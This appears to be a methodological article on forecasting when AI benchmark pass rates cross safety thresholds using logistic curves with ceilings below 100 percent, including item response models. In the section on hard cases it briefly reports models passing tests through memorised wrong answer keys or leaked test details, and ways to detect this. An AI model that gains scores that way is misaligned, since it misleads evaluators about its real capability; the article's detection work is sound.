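# Fitting a ceiling below 100 percent in logistic models of AI capability trends

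## Logistic curves, ceilings and crossing dates

Researchers often measure an AI system's capability by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and recording the share it gets right, called the pass rate, p. When they plot the pass rates of successive systems against time, the points often form an S-shaped curve that starts low, climbs steeply and then flattens. The logistic curve is a standard formula for this shape. A forecaster can fit it to past pass rates and extend it to estimate the date when systems will reach a chosen pass rate.

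The simplest logistic curve flattens at 100 percent. Real scores often flatten lower because the answer key contains errors, capable systems still make mistakes, or some questions remain too hard. A forecaster can account for this by giving the curve a ceiling, d, below 1, which it approaches but never passes.

### Why evaluators want a date

Several AI companies have tied their safety measures to capability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these as the levels at which access to a model would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one, Google's planned responses include tighter security around the model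 and safeguards on its release.

Building safeguards takes time, and so does testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that human-subject studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, while models advance from week to week. It proposes predicting a new model's result from its cheaper benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction passes a preset threshold. Google handles the delay with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may adjust them if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. The buffer's necessary width depends on when models could reach the critical level.

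Developers of the most advanced AI models can use the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

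Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives forecasts a more direct role. The company treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that expectations matter because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research that produced it has already taken place. A crossing can also be discovered late. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant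 researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. Anthropic's threshold is a pace of progress, but the same delay occurs with a test-score threshold when models pass it between two assessments.

Most of these thresholds are described in words, so to forecast a crossing with a curve, an evaluator has to choose a test and a pass rate on it, τ, to represent the description. The choice can be fairly loose. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 0.9 in their forecasts of AI agents' scores on software engineering and cybersecurity tests, and called it an arbitrary marker of strong performance.

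### Building the curve one parameter at a time

A straight line is a poor model of a pass rate because it has no bounds. If systems score 60 percent and gain 20 points a year, a line puts them at 120 percent three years later. The S shape of a logistic curve also has a natural explanation, because the questions in a test differ in difficulty. A weak system that improves a little can answer only a few more questions, the easiest ones. The same improvement adds many more in the middle of the range, where most of the questions lie, and few near the top, where only a handful of hard ones remain.

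The logistic function captures this:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.50 at z = 0, 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.98 at z = 4. Its value at −z is 1 minus its value at z, so at z = −2 it equals 0.12.

The first parameter is the midpoint, m, which slides the curve left or right: p = σ(x − m) reaches one half at x = m. The second is the slope, a, which sets how fast the curve rises: p = σ(a(x − m)). Solving this two-parameter version for a(x − m) gives

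ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(x − m)

The left side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It has no upper or lower bound, and plotted against x it is a straight line of slope a. If x counts years and a is 2, each year adds 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. Even odds become 7.4 to one after a year (88 percent) and about 55 to one after two (98 percent). Forecasters can therefore extrapolate a straight line, provided that they fit it to logits and that the curve really does run from 0 to 1.

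It may not start at 0. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right. The third parameter, the floor c, lifts the bottom of the curve to that level: p = c + (1 − c) σ(a(x − m)). The fourth parameter, the ceiling d, lowers the top in the same way, which gives the four-parameter logistic curve:

p(x) = c + (d − c) σ(a(x − m))

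At x = m, the curve is now halfway between the floor and the ceiling, at (c + d)/2. It is steepest there, with a slope of a(d − c)/4.

The formula comes from the statistics of educational and psychological testing. Pavlech and Martinková, in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, credit it to work by Barton and Lord from 1981 and show that it is equivalent to a two-stage process. A respondent is first either able to solve a given question, with probability σ, or unable to. An able respondent then answers correctly with probability d, which allows for lapses of attention, while one who is unable guesses correctly with probability c. The chance of a correct answer is therefore dσ + c(1 − σ), which rearranges to the formula above. The simpler models are special cases. Setting d = 1 removes the lapses, and also setting c = 0 removes the guessing, which leaves the plain logistic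 curve. A forecaster who fits that curve has therefore chosen a ceiling of 1.

Forecasters commonly estimate the parameters by least squares or maximum likelihood. Least squares minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between observed and predicted pass rates. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. With either method, the forecaster can estimate all four parameters from the data or fix some of them beforehand.

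### What goes on the horizontal axis

The simplest choice for x is the release date. Pimpale and colleagues concede that the passage of time does not itself improve models, but they expect the date to reflect both better algorithms and growing amounts of computing. They fit their trends over time to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored, so their forecast crossing date is for the best system available. A second choice is the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is closer to a cause of progress, but developers no longer publish the figure for most frontier models.

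A third is an estimate of the model's general ability. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such estimates. One was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the earlier models' scores and predicted the later models' scores. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.068 with the principal component, 0.080 with Elo, 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with the release date.

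A forecast based on ability takes two steps. A straight line maps date to ability, and a logistic curve maps ability to pass rate. For frontier models, forecasting through the principal component instead of from date alone cut the error from 0.125 to 0.082, though few models lie on the frontier and these figures are noisy. The two steps together still give a logistic curve in time, whose slope is the product of the two slopes. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that frontier ability grows by about 0.55 units a year on its own scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A test whose curve has slope 3.6 per unit of that ability would then have a slope of about 2 per year. The same paper notes that a test can be too hard or too easy to tell models apart. This happens at the flat ends of the logistic curve, where a large difference in ability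 barely changes the score.

When the horizontal axis is task length, each system has its own curve, which falls because systems succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. In the formula, a is negative, x is usually the logarithm of the human working time, and the ceiling is the pass rate on very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines a system's time horizon at probability q as the task length at which this curve passes through q. The threshold is then often a task length, such as a working week, and forecasters extrapolate the trend in horizons across successive systems.

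Horizons have no upper bound, unlike pass rates, but they carry much the same information. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model. If a task consists of n independent steps and the system fails each with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693, and the horizon grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

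The conversion, however, depends on the slope of the logistic curve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on labour-market tasks, models success in logits against task duration and cautions that the doubling time of feasible task length depends on this slope. Suppose the logit rises by 2 a year at every task length. Feasible length then doubles about every four months if the logit falls by 1 for each unit of log duration, and about every two months if it falls by only 0.5. The study therefore prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates.

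### The crossing date

Let x be the release date, t, and let the threshold τ be a pass rate. The crossing date t* is the time at which p(t*) = τ. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the height of the curve gives

σ(a(t* − m)) = (τ − c)/(d − c)

The right side is the share of the climb from floor to ceiling that systems have completed when they reach the threshold. The share still ahead of them is (d − τ)/(d − c). Taking the logit means dividing the first share by the second, which cancels d − c, and then taking the logarithm:

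a(t* − m) = ln((τ − c)/(d − τ))

t* = m + (1/a) ln((τ − c)/(d − τ))

If the threshold is halfway up the curve, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the crossing date is the midpoint. A higher threshold makes the fraction larger and the crossing date later, but the delay is smaller when the slope is steeper.

The logarithm is defined only when the fraction is positive. Any threshold of interest lies above the floor, so τ − c is positive, and the fraction is positive only if d is greater than τ. The curve therefore crosses only thresholds below the ceiling, and t* goes to infinity as τ approaches d from below. If d = 1, a rising curve eventually reaches every threshold below 100 percent, so a forecaster who fixes the ceiling there rules out, before looking at any data, the possibility that the curve never reaches such a threshold.

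### A running example

In this example, guessing never succeeds on the test, so the floor is 0, and the true ceiling is 0.90. The slope is 2 per year, and time is measured in years from the midpoint, so m = 0. The threshold is a pass rate of 0.80.

| Year | Pass rate | Distance below the ceiling | Logit of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 0.793 | −2.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.242 | 0.658 | −1.14 |
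| 0.0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.793 | 0.107 | 1.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 0.043 | 1.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.884 | 0.016 | 2.03 |

After one year, systems are just short of the 0.80 threshold. The formula gives a crossing time of ½ ln(0.80/0.10) = ½ ln 8 ≈ 1.04 years. A straight line through the curve's midpoint, with the same slope as the curve there, would reach 0.80 after 0.78 years and pass 100 percent after 1.22 years.

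The pass rate gains 21 points in the half-year after the midpoint but under 3 in the last half-year of the table, so it takes longer to reach thresholds near the ceiling. Raising τ to 0.85 delays the crossing to 1.42 years after the midpoint, and raising it to 0.89 delays it to 2.24 years, while a threshold of 0.90 is never reached.

The logits also bend. With a ceiling of 1, they would rise by exactly 1 every half-year. With a ceiling of 0.90, the steps shrink from 0.98 at the start of the table to 0.24 at the end, because the logit cannot exceed ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. But the steps over the first three rows are 0.98 and 0.94, so a forecaster with a few noisy scores from that period could easily mistake the trend for a straight line, which would imply a ceiling of 100 percent.

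The ceiling is given in the example, but in practice forecasters have only the scores, often mostly from the lower part of the curve. Can they estimate the ceiling from such data? If they get it wrong, how far does the crossing date move, given that it depends on the often small difference between d and τ?

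## What a ceiling below 100 percent can mean

Suppose a forecaster fits the four-parameter curve and gets a ceiling of 0.90, as in the running example. The forecast depends on why systems miss the last tenth of the test, which the fit doesn't explain. If the answer key is wrong for those questions, the systems may already have mastered the skill. If the questions are too hard for current training methods, a new method could raise scores above 90 percent next year.

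### Five reasons for a plateau

Some questions are impossible to pass by doing the work correctly because of *test errors*, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes a school mathematics problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose hidden checks require a function name that isn't in the instructions, so many working solutions fail.

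A *slip* is a system's failure on a question it is able to answer. A system that slips with probability 0.10 on every question scores about 90 percent on a test that has no errors, and the questions it gets wrong vary each time it takes the test.

An *out-of-reach question* is a valid question that no existing system can answer. Whether a question is out of reach depends on the date, and the definition doesn't specify why systems fail or how long they will keep failing.

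A *recipe limit* is the pass rate that systems trained in one way approach as developers give them more data and computing. Systems trained another way may have a higher limit, and so may people. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found plateaus for 65 concepts that language models tried to convey to one another. Among the concepts for which the researchers found studies of human agreement, people agreed moderately or well on 76 percent.

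In a *capability plateau*, the best systems stop improving, however they are built or trained, even though they still get some valid test questions wrong. If the horizontal axis is the release date, this lowers the fitted ceiling. If the axis is an estimate of ability, the best systems stop moving to the right, but the curve itself may still rise to 100 percent. The plateau then appears in the trend of ability over time.

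Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts the history of the airspeed record, which includes both recipe limits and a lasting plateau. Propeller aircraft and turbojets each improved until they neared their limits, and each time engineers then went faster with a new kind of engine. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

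Several of these causes can act on one test. Let w be the share of questions with test errors, u the share out of reach, and s the slip probability on the rest. Without guessing, scores level off at

(1 − w − u)(1 − s)

If w is 0.10 and the others are zero, the plateau is at 0.90. If w is 0.04 and u and s are both 0.03, it is at 0.93 × 0.97, which is also about 0.90. An evaluator needs more than the overall pass rate to tell such cases apart.

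### Retries, repairs and better systems

| Cause | The same system tries again | Someone repairs the test | A much better system arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test errors | It fails the same questions | Scores rise | Scores stay flat |
| Slips | It fails different questions | Scores stay flat | Scores rise if it slips less |
| Out-of-reach questions | It fails the same questions | Scores stay flat | Scores rise |
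| Recipe limit | It fails mostly the same questions | Scores stay flat | Scores rise, but only a new recipe can produce such a system |
| Capability plateau | It fails mostly the same questions | Scores stay flat | None arrives while the plateau lasts |

Retrying every question is the easiest of these tests. If a system slips with probability 0.10 on each attempt and tries every question five times, it will answer practically all of them correctly at least once, but only 59 percent of them correctly all five times. If it never slips and a tenth of the questions are faulty or out of reach, both figures are 90 percent. Evaluators call these measures pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) computes both from ten runs of each of 500 tasks.

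Slips tend to cluster in a minority of tasks, so a single slip probability for a whole test is a simplification. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an AI agent repeatedly on 87 tasks and found that scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007 on the median task, but 0.350 on the minority of tasks where they varied. Other failures recur consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes one class of tasks in which 11 of 13 agents never succeeded in all three attempts at any task. If those agents had failed only through slips, with a probability of 0.10 per attempt, they would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 73 percent of the tasks.

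The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to see how many it could solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in a single run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5, so Epoch AI expected the total to stay below 50 percent with more runs. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and every attempt failed.

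The difference between slips and out-of-reach questions is a matter of degree. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs about 710 for an even chance of one success, yet Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach. An evaluator therefore has to state how many attempts a model gets before a question counts as out of reach. Retries are also misleading on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing blindly among four options has a 76 percent chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

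Repairing a test can separate errors in the test from questions beyond a system's ability, but retrying the questions cannot, because the system consistently fails in both cases. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned a sample of SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On a set of pronoun puzzles, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of those failures were real.

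Until a benchmark is repaired, it is easy to misjudge how much of the shortfall comes from errors and how much from difficulty. In October 2025 Epoch AI guessed that all the models then available would together solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath, however often they tried. It attributed the shortfall to errors in up to 10 percent of the problems and to the difficulty of about another 20 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Not all of those errors necessarily prevented a correct answer, but some of the problems that had seemed too hard may have been faulty.

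More capable systems later answered much of this question. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on Tier 4, a separate and harder set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the revised Tier 4. The model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The repair, which corrected 12 problems and removed 7, explains only part of the rise. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 only because of the errors, its repaired score would have been about 73 percent, and the remaining 25 points came from a more capable system.

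### Three hard cases

**A system can memorise wrong answer keys.** If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent, but one trained on the wrong keys can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth about 6 points of the total score. In one of them, the hidden checks required a parameter that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that parameter from the software's later history.

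In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error, the lowest expected error that any classifier can achieve. If doctors split 70 to 30 over a scan, for instance, no classifier can match a randomly chosen doctor's label more than 70 percent of the time on average. They treat an error rate below the Bayes error as a warning sign. It may mean that the system has overfitted to the test set.

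It may also mean that the auditors counted too many errors, or that the system guessed what the test's author wanted. Rewording the questions helps to decide between explanations. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares results on the original wording and on a paraphrase. A system with the skill does equally well on both, while one that has memorised the question does better on the original. Where the answer key is wrong, a more direct check is to correct it and rescore the old answers. On those questions, the correction lowers the score of a system that memorised the key and raises the score of one with the skill.

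An unreliable environment can make a task fail one attempt in ten even when the system does nothing wrong. These failures are intermittent, like a system's slips, but they are test errors, and repairing the test removes them. Each such task lowers the ceiling by only a tenth as much as a task with a wrong answer key. Retrying the task with one system cannot show whether the system or the environment caused the failures. The evaluator can check by submitting a known correct solution many times. If it still fails one time in ten, the environment is at fault.

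Comparing systems gives a weaker clue, since a faulty environment should affect all capable systems similarly. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 percent for one agent to 46 percent for another, on the same 50 tasks under the same conditions, so the environment cannot explain all of the variation. The rest is not necessarily due to carelessness. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates ambiguous instructions and changes of plan between attempts as other sources of unreliability.

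**A plateau that ends when a new training method appears.** For years, programs that pick the dictionary sense of a word in context scored between 79 and 83 percent on the standard test, and researchers thought the programs' design was the obstacle. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models now reach about 95 percent on a repaired version of the test. The repair changed or removed 267 of 4,917 items, which could have raised a score of 83 percent by at most about 5 points, so at least 7 points of the gain came from better systems.

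The older programs had not reached the limit of their design either. Philippov and colleagues retrained three of them on corrected training data without changing their design, and the programs gained several points on tests that the correction had not changed. The old plateau was therefore due partly to errors in the tests and partly to how the programs were built and trained, including the data they were trained on.

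### From flat scores to a ceiling

Suppose that the latest systems all score about 90 percent. To conclude that 90 percent is the ceiling, a forecaster needs five premises:

1. The true pass rates have stopped rising, and not just the measured ones.
2. The systems' ability has gone on rising in the meantime.
3. Systems gain points only through ability.
4. The answer key, the environment and the tools will stay the same.
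5. More able systems, including those trained in other ways, will fail just as often.

Noise can undermine the first premise. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 90 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, enough to hide a slow rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test stagnated when evaluators cannot reliably tell the top models apart, and saturated only when the scores are also near the test's ceiling. But they use the highest observed score as a stand-in for that ceiling, and acknowledge that the two conditions are often hard to distinguish. Their saturation index measures how tightly the top scores cluster, so a high value alone does not show that 90 percent is the limit.

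A capability plateau breaks the second premise, and results on other tests can show whether one has occurred. In Vals AI's archived results for *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model from February 2026 still led in September with 95.45 percent, just ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20 percent. The gains on FrontierMath show that AI progress had not halted in general. The last 5 percent on GPQA Diamond could still come from faulty questions, slips or questions that are too hard for current models.

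The memorised answer key violates the assumption that points come only from ability. Repairing test errors, including unreliable environments, violates the assumption that the test stays the same. A change of tools can also violate it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its reasoning between steps. A forecaster who had seen results from only the first setup could have mistaken a limit of the software for a limit of the model.

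The last premise fails when the ceiling comes from out-of-reach questions or recipe limits, as it did in word-sense disambiguation when new methods arrived. It also fails for slips if better systems make fewer of them, and Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were generally also more reliable. The inference is safest when the ceiling comes from test errors that nobody repairs and no system memorises.

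### When to correct the score

A forecaster can correct for a ceiling of 0.90 by dividing every pass rate by 0.90. If the ceiling exists because a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, the corrected rate is the share of valid questions that a system gets right, which is what the test was meant to measure. If the ceiling comes from slips, the corrected rate estimates the share of questions the system is able to answer. That is the right quantity when users can check the results and try again, as an attacker looking for a working exploit often can. The uncorrected score is more useful to an operator who leaves a system unsupervised, because no one catches its slips.

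A ceiling caused by out-of-reach questions, recipe limits or a capability plateau reflects what systems can do, and dividing scores by the ceiling would hide that. With a ceiling of 90 percent, a system that fails a tenth of the valid questions would get a corrected score of 100 percent, even though those questions may be the ones that matter most for a safety threshold. A later system that answered every question correctly would get a corrected score of 111 percent.

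The correction can also lead a forecaster to predict a crossing that never happens. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.90, so the raw pass rate never reaches a threshold of 0.95. After division by 0.90, the corrected rate reaches that threshold 1.47 years after the midpoint, when the raw pass rate is 0.855. This date is right if the missing tenth consists of questions with wrong answer keys, because systems then solve 95 percent of the valid questions. But if the missing tenth consists of valid questions that systems can't solve, they solve only 85.5 percent of the valid questions at that date and never reach 95 percent.

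## Ceilings for single questions in item response models

When scores on a test level off at 90 percent, the overall curve does not show which questions account for the remaining 10 percent. Some questions may be impossible to pass, or systems may occasionally fail on any of them. An item response model can in principle distinguish these cases, because each question has its own curve and ceiling. Psychologists developed these models for exams and questionnaires, and AI researchers now fit them to tables of which system passed which question.

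### From two parameters to four

The model assumes that every system has an ability, θ, on one scale that applies to all the questions. In the two-parameter version, a system with ability θ passes question i with probability

p_i(θ) = σ(a_i(θ − m_i))

The midpoint m_i is the question's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The slope a_i measures how sharply the question separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A third parameter, the floor c_i, allows for guessing, and the fourth, d_i, is the question's ceiling:

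p_i(θ) = c_i + (d_i − c_i) σ(a_i(θ − m_i))

The formula is the same as for a whole test, but each question has its own four parameters. For a sound question with ceiling d_i, 1 − d_i is the slip probability, which perception researchers call the lapse rate. A question with a wrong answer key has a ceiling near 0, unless systems have memorised the key.

The ceiling also affects how far a failure should lower the estimate of a system's ability. For example, an easy question might have difficulty −2, slope 1 and no guessing. If its ceiling is 1, an average system (θ = 0) fails it 12 percent of the time and a very able system (θ = 4) only 0.25 percent of the time, so the average system is 48 times as likely to fail. With a ceiling of 0.98, the failure rates rise to 14 and 2.2 percent, and the ratio drops to about 6. In a model without ceilings, one careless mistake therefore sharply lowers the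 estimate of an able system's ability.

### A parameter that researchers dropped and took up again

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, used four sets of students' test results to compare the three-parameter model with a four-parameter model whose ceiling they set just below 1. The lower ceiling raised the likelihood in only two of the four sets, and the estimates of the students' abilities generally stayed the same. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* suggests that this negative conclusion, which Hambleton and Swaminathan echoed in 1985, may explain why research on the four-parameter model then stagnated for a quarter of a century. But a ceiling so close to 1 could hardly have changed the fit much, so their results provide little evidence about questions whose ceiling is 0.8.

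Interest revived through personality questionnaires, where there are no right answers. Reise and Waller (2003), in *How Many IRT Parameters Does It Take to Model Psychopathology Items?*, studied 15 scales from a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders in adolescents. They fitted only the two- and three-parameter models, but their results pointed towards a fourth parameter, because on a questionnaire the direction of scoring is a matter of choice. If the answer "yes" has a floor of c and no ceiling, the chance of a "no" is

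1 − [c + (1 − c) σ(z)] = (1 − c) σ(−z)

This curve has no floor but a ceiling of 1 − c, so a floor of 0.10 when a scale is scored in one direction becomes a ceiling of 0.90 when it is scored in the other. Reise and Waller found that 10 to 30 percent of the items had floors of at least 0.10 when they scored the scales towards illness or away from it, and they attributed this to ambiguous wording. The evidence for the extra parameter was mixed, since a likelihood test favoured the three-parameter model but the residuals barely differed. In *Bayesian Modal Estimation of the Four-Parameter Item Response Model*, Waller and Feuerstahler later fitted the full four-parameter model to three scales from the same questionnaire and found that it fitted better than simpler models.

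In educational testing, the case for a ceiling came from adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. An able student who slips on the first two questions gets easy ones next and has to recover from a low ability estimate. Rulison and Loken found in 2009 that the four-parameter model let such students recover faster. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model* (2010), Loken and Rulison generated answers from a four-parameter model and fitted models with two, three and four parameters to them. The three models' ability estimates correlated almost perfectly, but at both ends of the scale the simpler models' confidence intervals missed the true ability too often. Forecasters who care about the strongest AI systems therefore need to account for ceilings, although people who only want to rank systems can often ignore them.

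*Bayesian estimation of the four-parameter IRT model using Gibbs sampling* (2015) reports that the four-parameter model does better than simpler ones only when the true ceiling is not 1. A ceiling below 1 doesn't always reflect errors or slips. In *Regularized Estimation of the Four-Parameter Logistic Model*, Battauz (2020) fitted the model to 3,247 Swiss students' answers about delinquency and found ceilings below 1 for using hashish and for selling drugs, meaning that even very delinquent teenagers don't necessarily do either.

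### How a fit finds the ceilings

The usual method is marginal maximum likelihood. Let y_ij be 1 if respondent j passes question i and 0 if not. If the respondent's ability were known, the probability of the whole set of answers would be a product with one factor per question, p_i(θ) for a pass and 1 − p_i(θ) for a failure. Since the ability is unknown, the method treats it as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, with density φ, and averages over all the possible values:

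L_j = ∫ φ(θ) ∏_i p_i(θ)^(y_ij) (1 − p_i(θ))^(1 − y_ij) dθ

The program then searches for the slopes, difficulties, floors and ceilings that make the product of all the L_j as large as possible.

Only respondents far above a question's difficulty provide much information about its ceiling, and there may be very few. On a question with slope 1 and average difficulty, a respondent needs an ability of 2.94 to be 95 percent of the way from floor to ceiling. If ability follows a standard normal distribution, fewer than 2 people in 1,000 are that able. For an easy question, with difficulty −1, the required ability falls to 1.94, but only about 26 people in 1,000 reach it. The manual for the testing program Winsteps, *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes*, warns that estimates may be poor where data near a floor or ceiling are sparse, and adds that many analysts fill in a value instead of estimating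 one.

Bayesian methods make up for sparse data with a prior, a probability distribution that the researcher chooses for each parameter before looking at the answers. According to *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), Loken and Rulison used strong priors, with ceilings centred near 0.8. With vague priors, their software could put a question's floor above its ceiling, and the estimates did not always converge. But Culpepper pointed out that a strong prior can cause serious errors if its centre is wrong. *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model* (Culpepper, 2015) found support in simulations for uniform priors instead, and applied them to 7,491 adolescents' answers to a bullying questionnaire.

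A uniform prior also pulls the estimated ceiling toward the prior's average. If the floor is 0.20 and the prior spreads the ceiling evenly between 0.20 and 1, that average is 0.60, and a question with little data will get an estimated ceiling near it. Pavlech and Martinková fitted a model with uniform priors to data from an admission test with 20 questions and 1,407 test takers. The model gave slightly lower ceilings than a conventional fit, and they named the prior as a possible reason.

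Battauz subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the squared differences between the questions' parameters. The penalty pulls all the ceilings towards a common value that the data determine, so she does not have to choose a centre. She sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data at each candidate strength and keeping the strength that best predicts the rest.

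### How large the errors are

To test the penalty, Battauz simulated exams with 30 questions. The questions' true ceilings ranged from 0.80 to 1, their floors ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, and their slopes averaged 1. She repeated each simulation 500 times. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the estimated ceilings.

| Respondents | Error with plain maximum likelihood | Error with the penalty |
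|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

These errors are very large for a parameter whose true values span only 0.20. Guessing 0.90 for every question, without using the data, would give a typical error of about 0.06. The penalized method needed 5,000 respondents to match that, and plain maximum likelihood did not match it at any of the three sample sizes. Plain maximum likelihood also estimated the slopes poorly. With 500 respondents, its typical error was 9.15 for slopes that averaged 1, and the penalty cut this to 1.71.

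With fewer respondents, the fit may not reach a solution. Pavlech and Martinková ran the standard maximum likelihood program 100 times for each combination of test length and sample size. It reached a solution in only 17 to 26 of the 100 runs with 50 respondents, and in 59 to 63 with 100 respondents. Even with 2,000 respondents, it reached a solution only 48 times on the 30-question test, though a higher iteration limit might have helped. Their Bayesian fits were more accurate, including on the larger samples, but with 2,000 respondents they took tens of minutes instead of a few seconds.

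Published error figures may also make the methods look more accurate than they are. Pavlech and Martinková compared accuracy only on the runs where the standard program finished. *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023), which simulates one question at a time with 500 to 5,000 respondents, likewise keeps only the runs where all four of its methods succeeded. Newer algorithms still need large samples. Guo, Sun and Li (2026), in *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision*, compared three Bayesian programs and found that all were more accurate with more respondents. Their own program was better at recovering ceilings in a setting with 5,000 respondents.

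AI evaluators rarely have anything like this many respondents. Pimpale and colleagues had 38 models for their forecasts, and a few hundred would be a large collection. Suppose eight systems are so able that only the ceiling limits them on a question. If the ceiling is 0.90 and they slip independently, there is a 43 percent chance that all eight pass, which is also the result we would see if the ceiling were 1. If all eight failed, that would be strong evidence that the question is flawed, provided the systems really are able enough. With so few systems, evaluators can detect a wrong answer key but can't measure a slip probability of a few percent.

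Unlike examiners of people, evaluators of AI can give a system the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts. This gives an accurate pass rate for that system on that question. But repeated attempts don't add systems of higher ability, so if the best system is still on the steep part of the curve, the ceiling will be as uncertain after a thousand attempts as it was before.

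### Why the ceiling depends on the assumed curve

More respondents would shrink these errors, but another difficulty is that θ is not observed. The program estimates both θ and the curves from the same passes and failures.

Suppose every question on a test has difficulty 0, slope 1, no floor and a ceiling of 0.90, so that a system passes each one with probability 0.9σ(θ). If we define a new ability scale, t, as the logit of that probability, every question has the curve σ(t), with a ceiling of 1. Both descriptions give every possible set of answers the same probability. On the θ scale, systems can improve forever, but the questions' ceiling limits scores to 90 percent. The t scale removes that ceiling from the questions and places the limit on ability instead, so capability plateaus at ln 9, or about 2.20.

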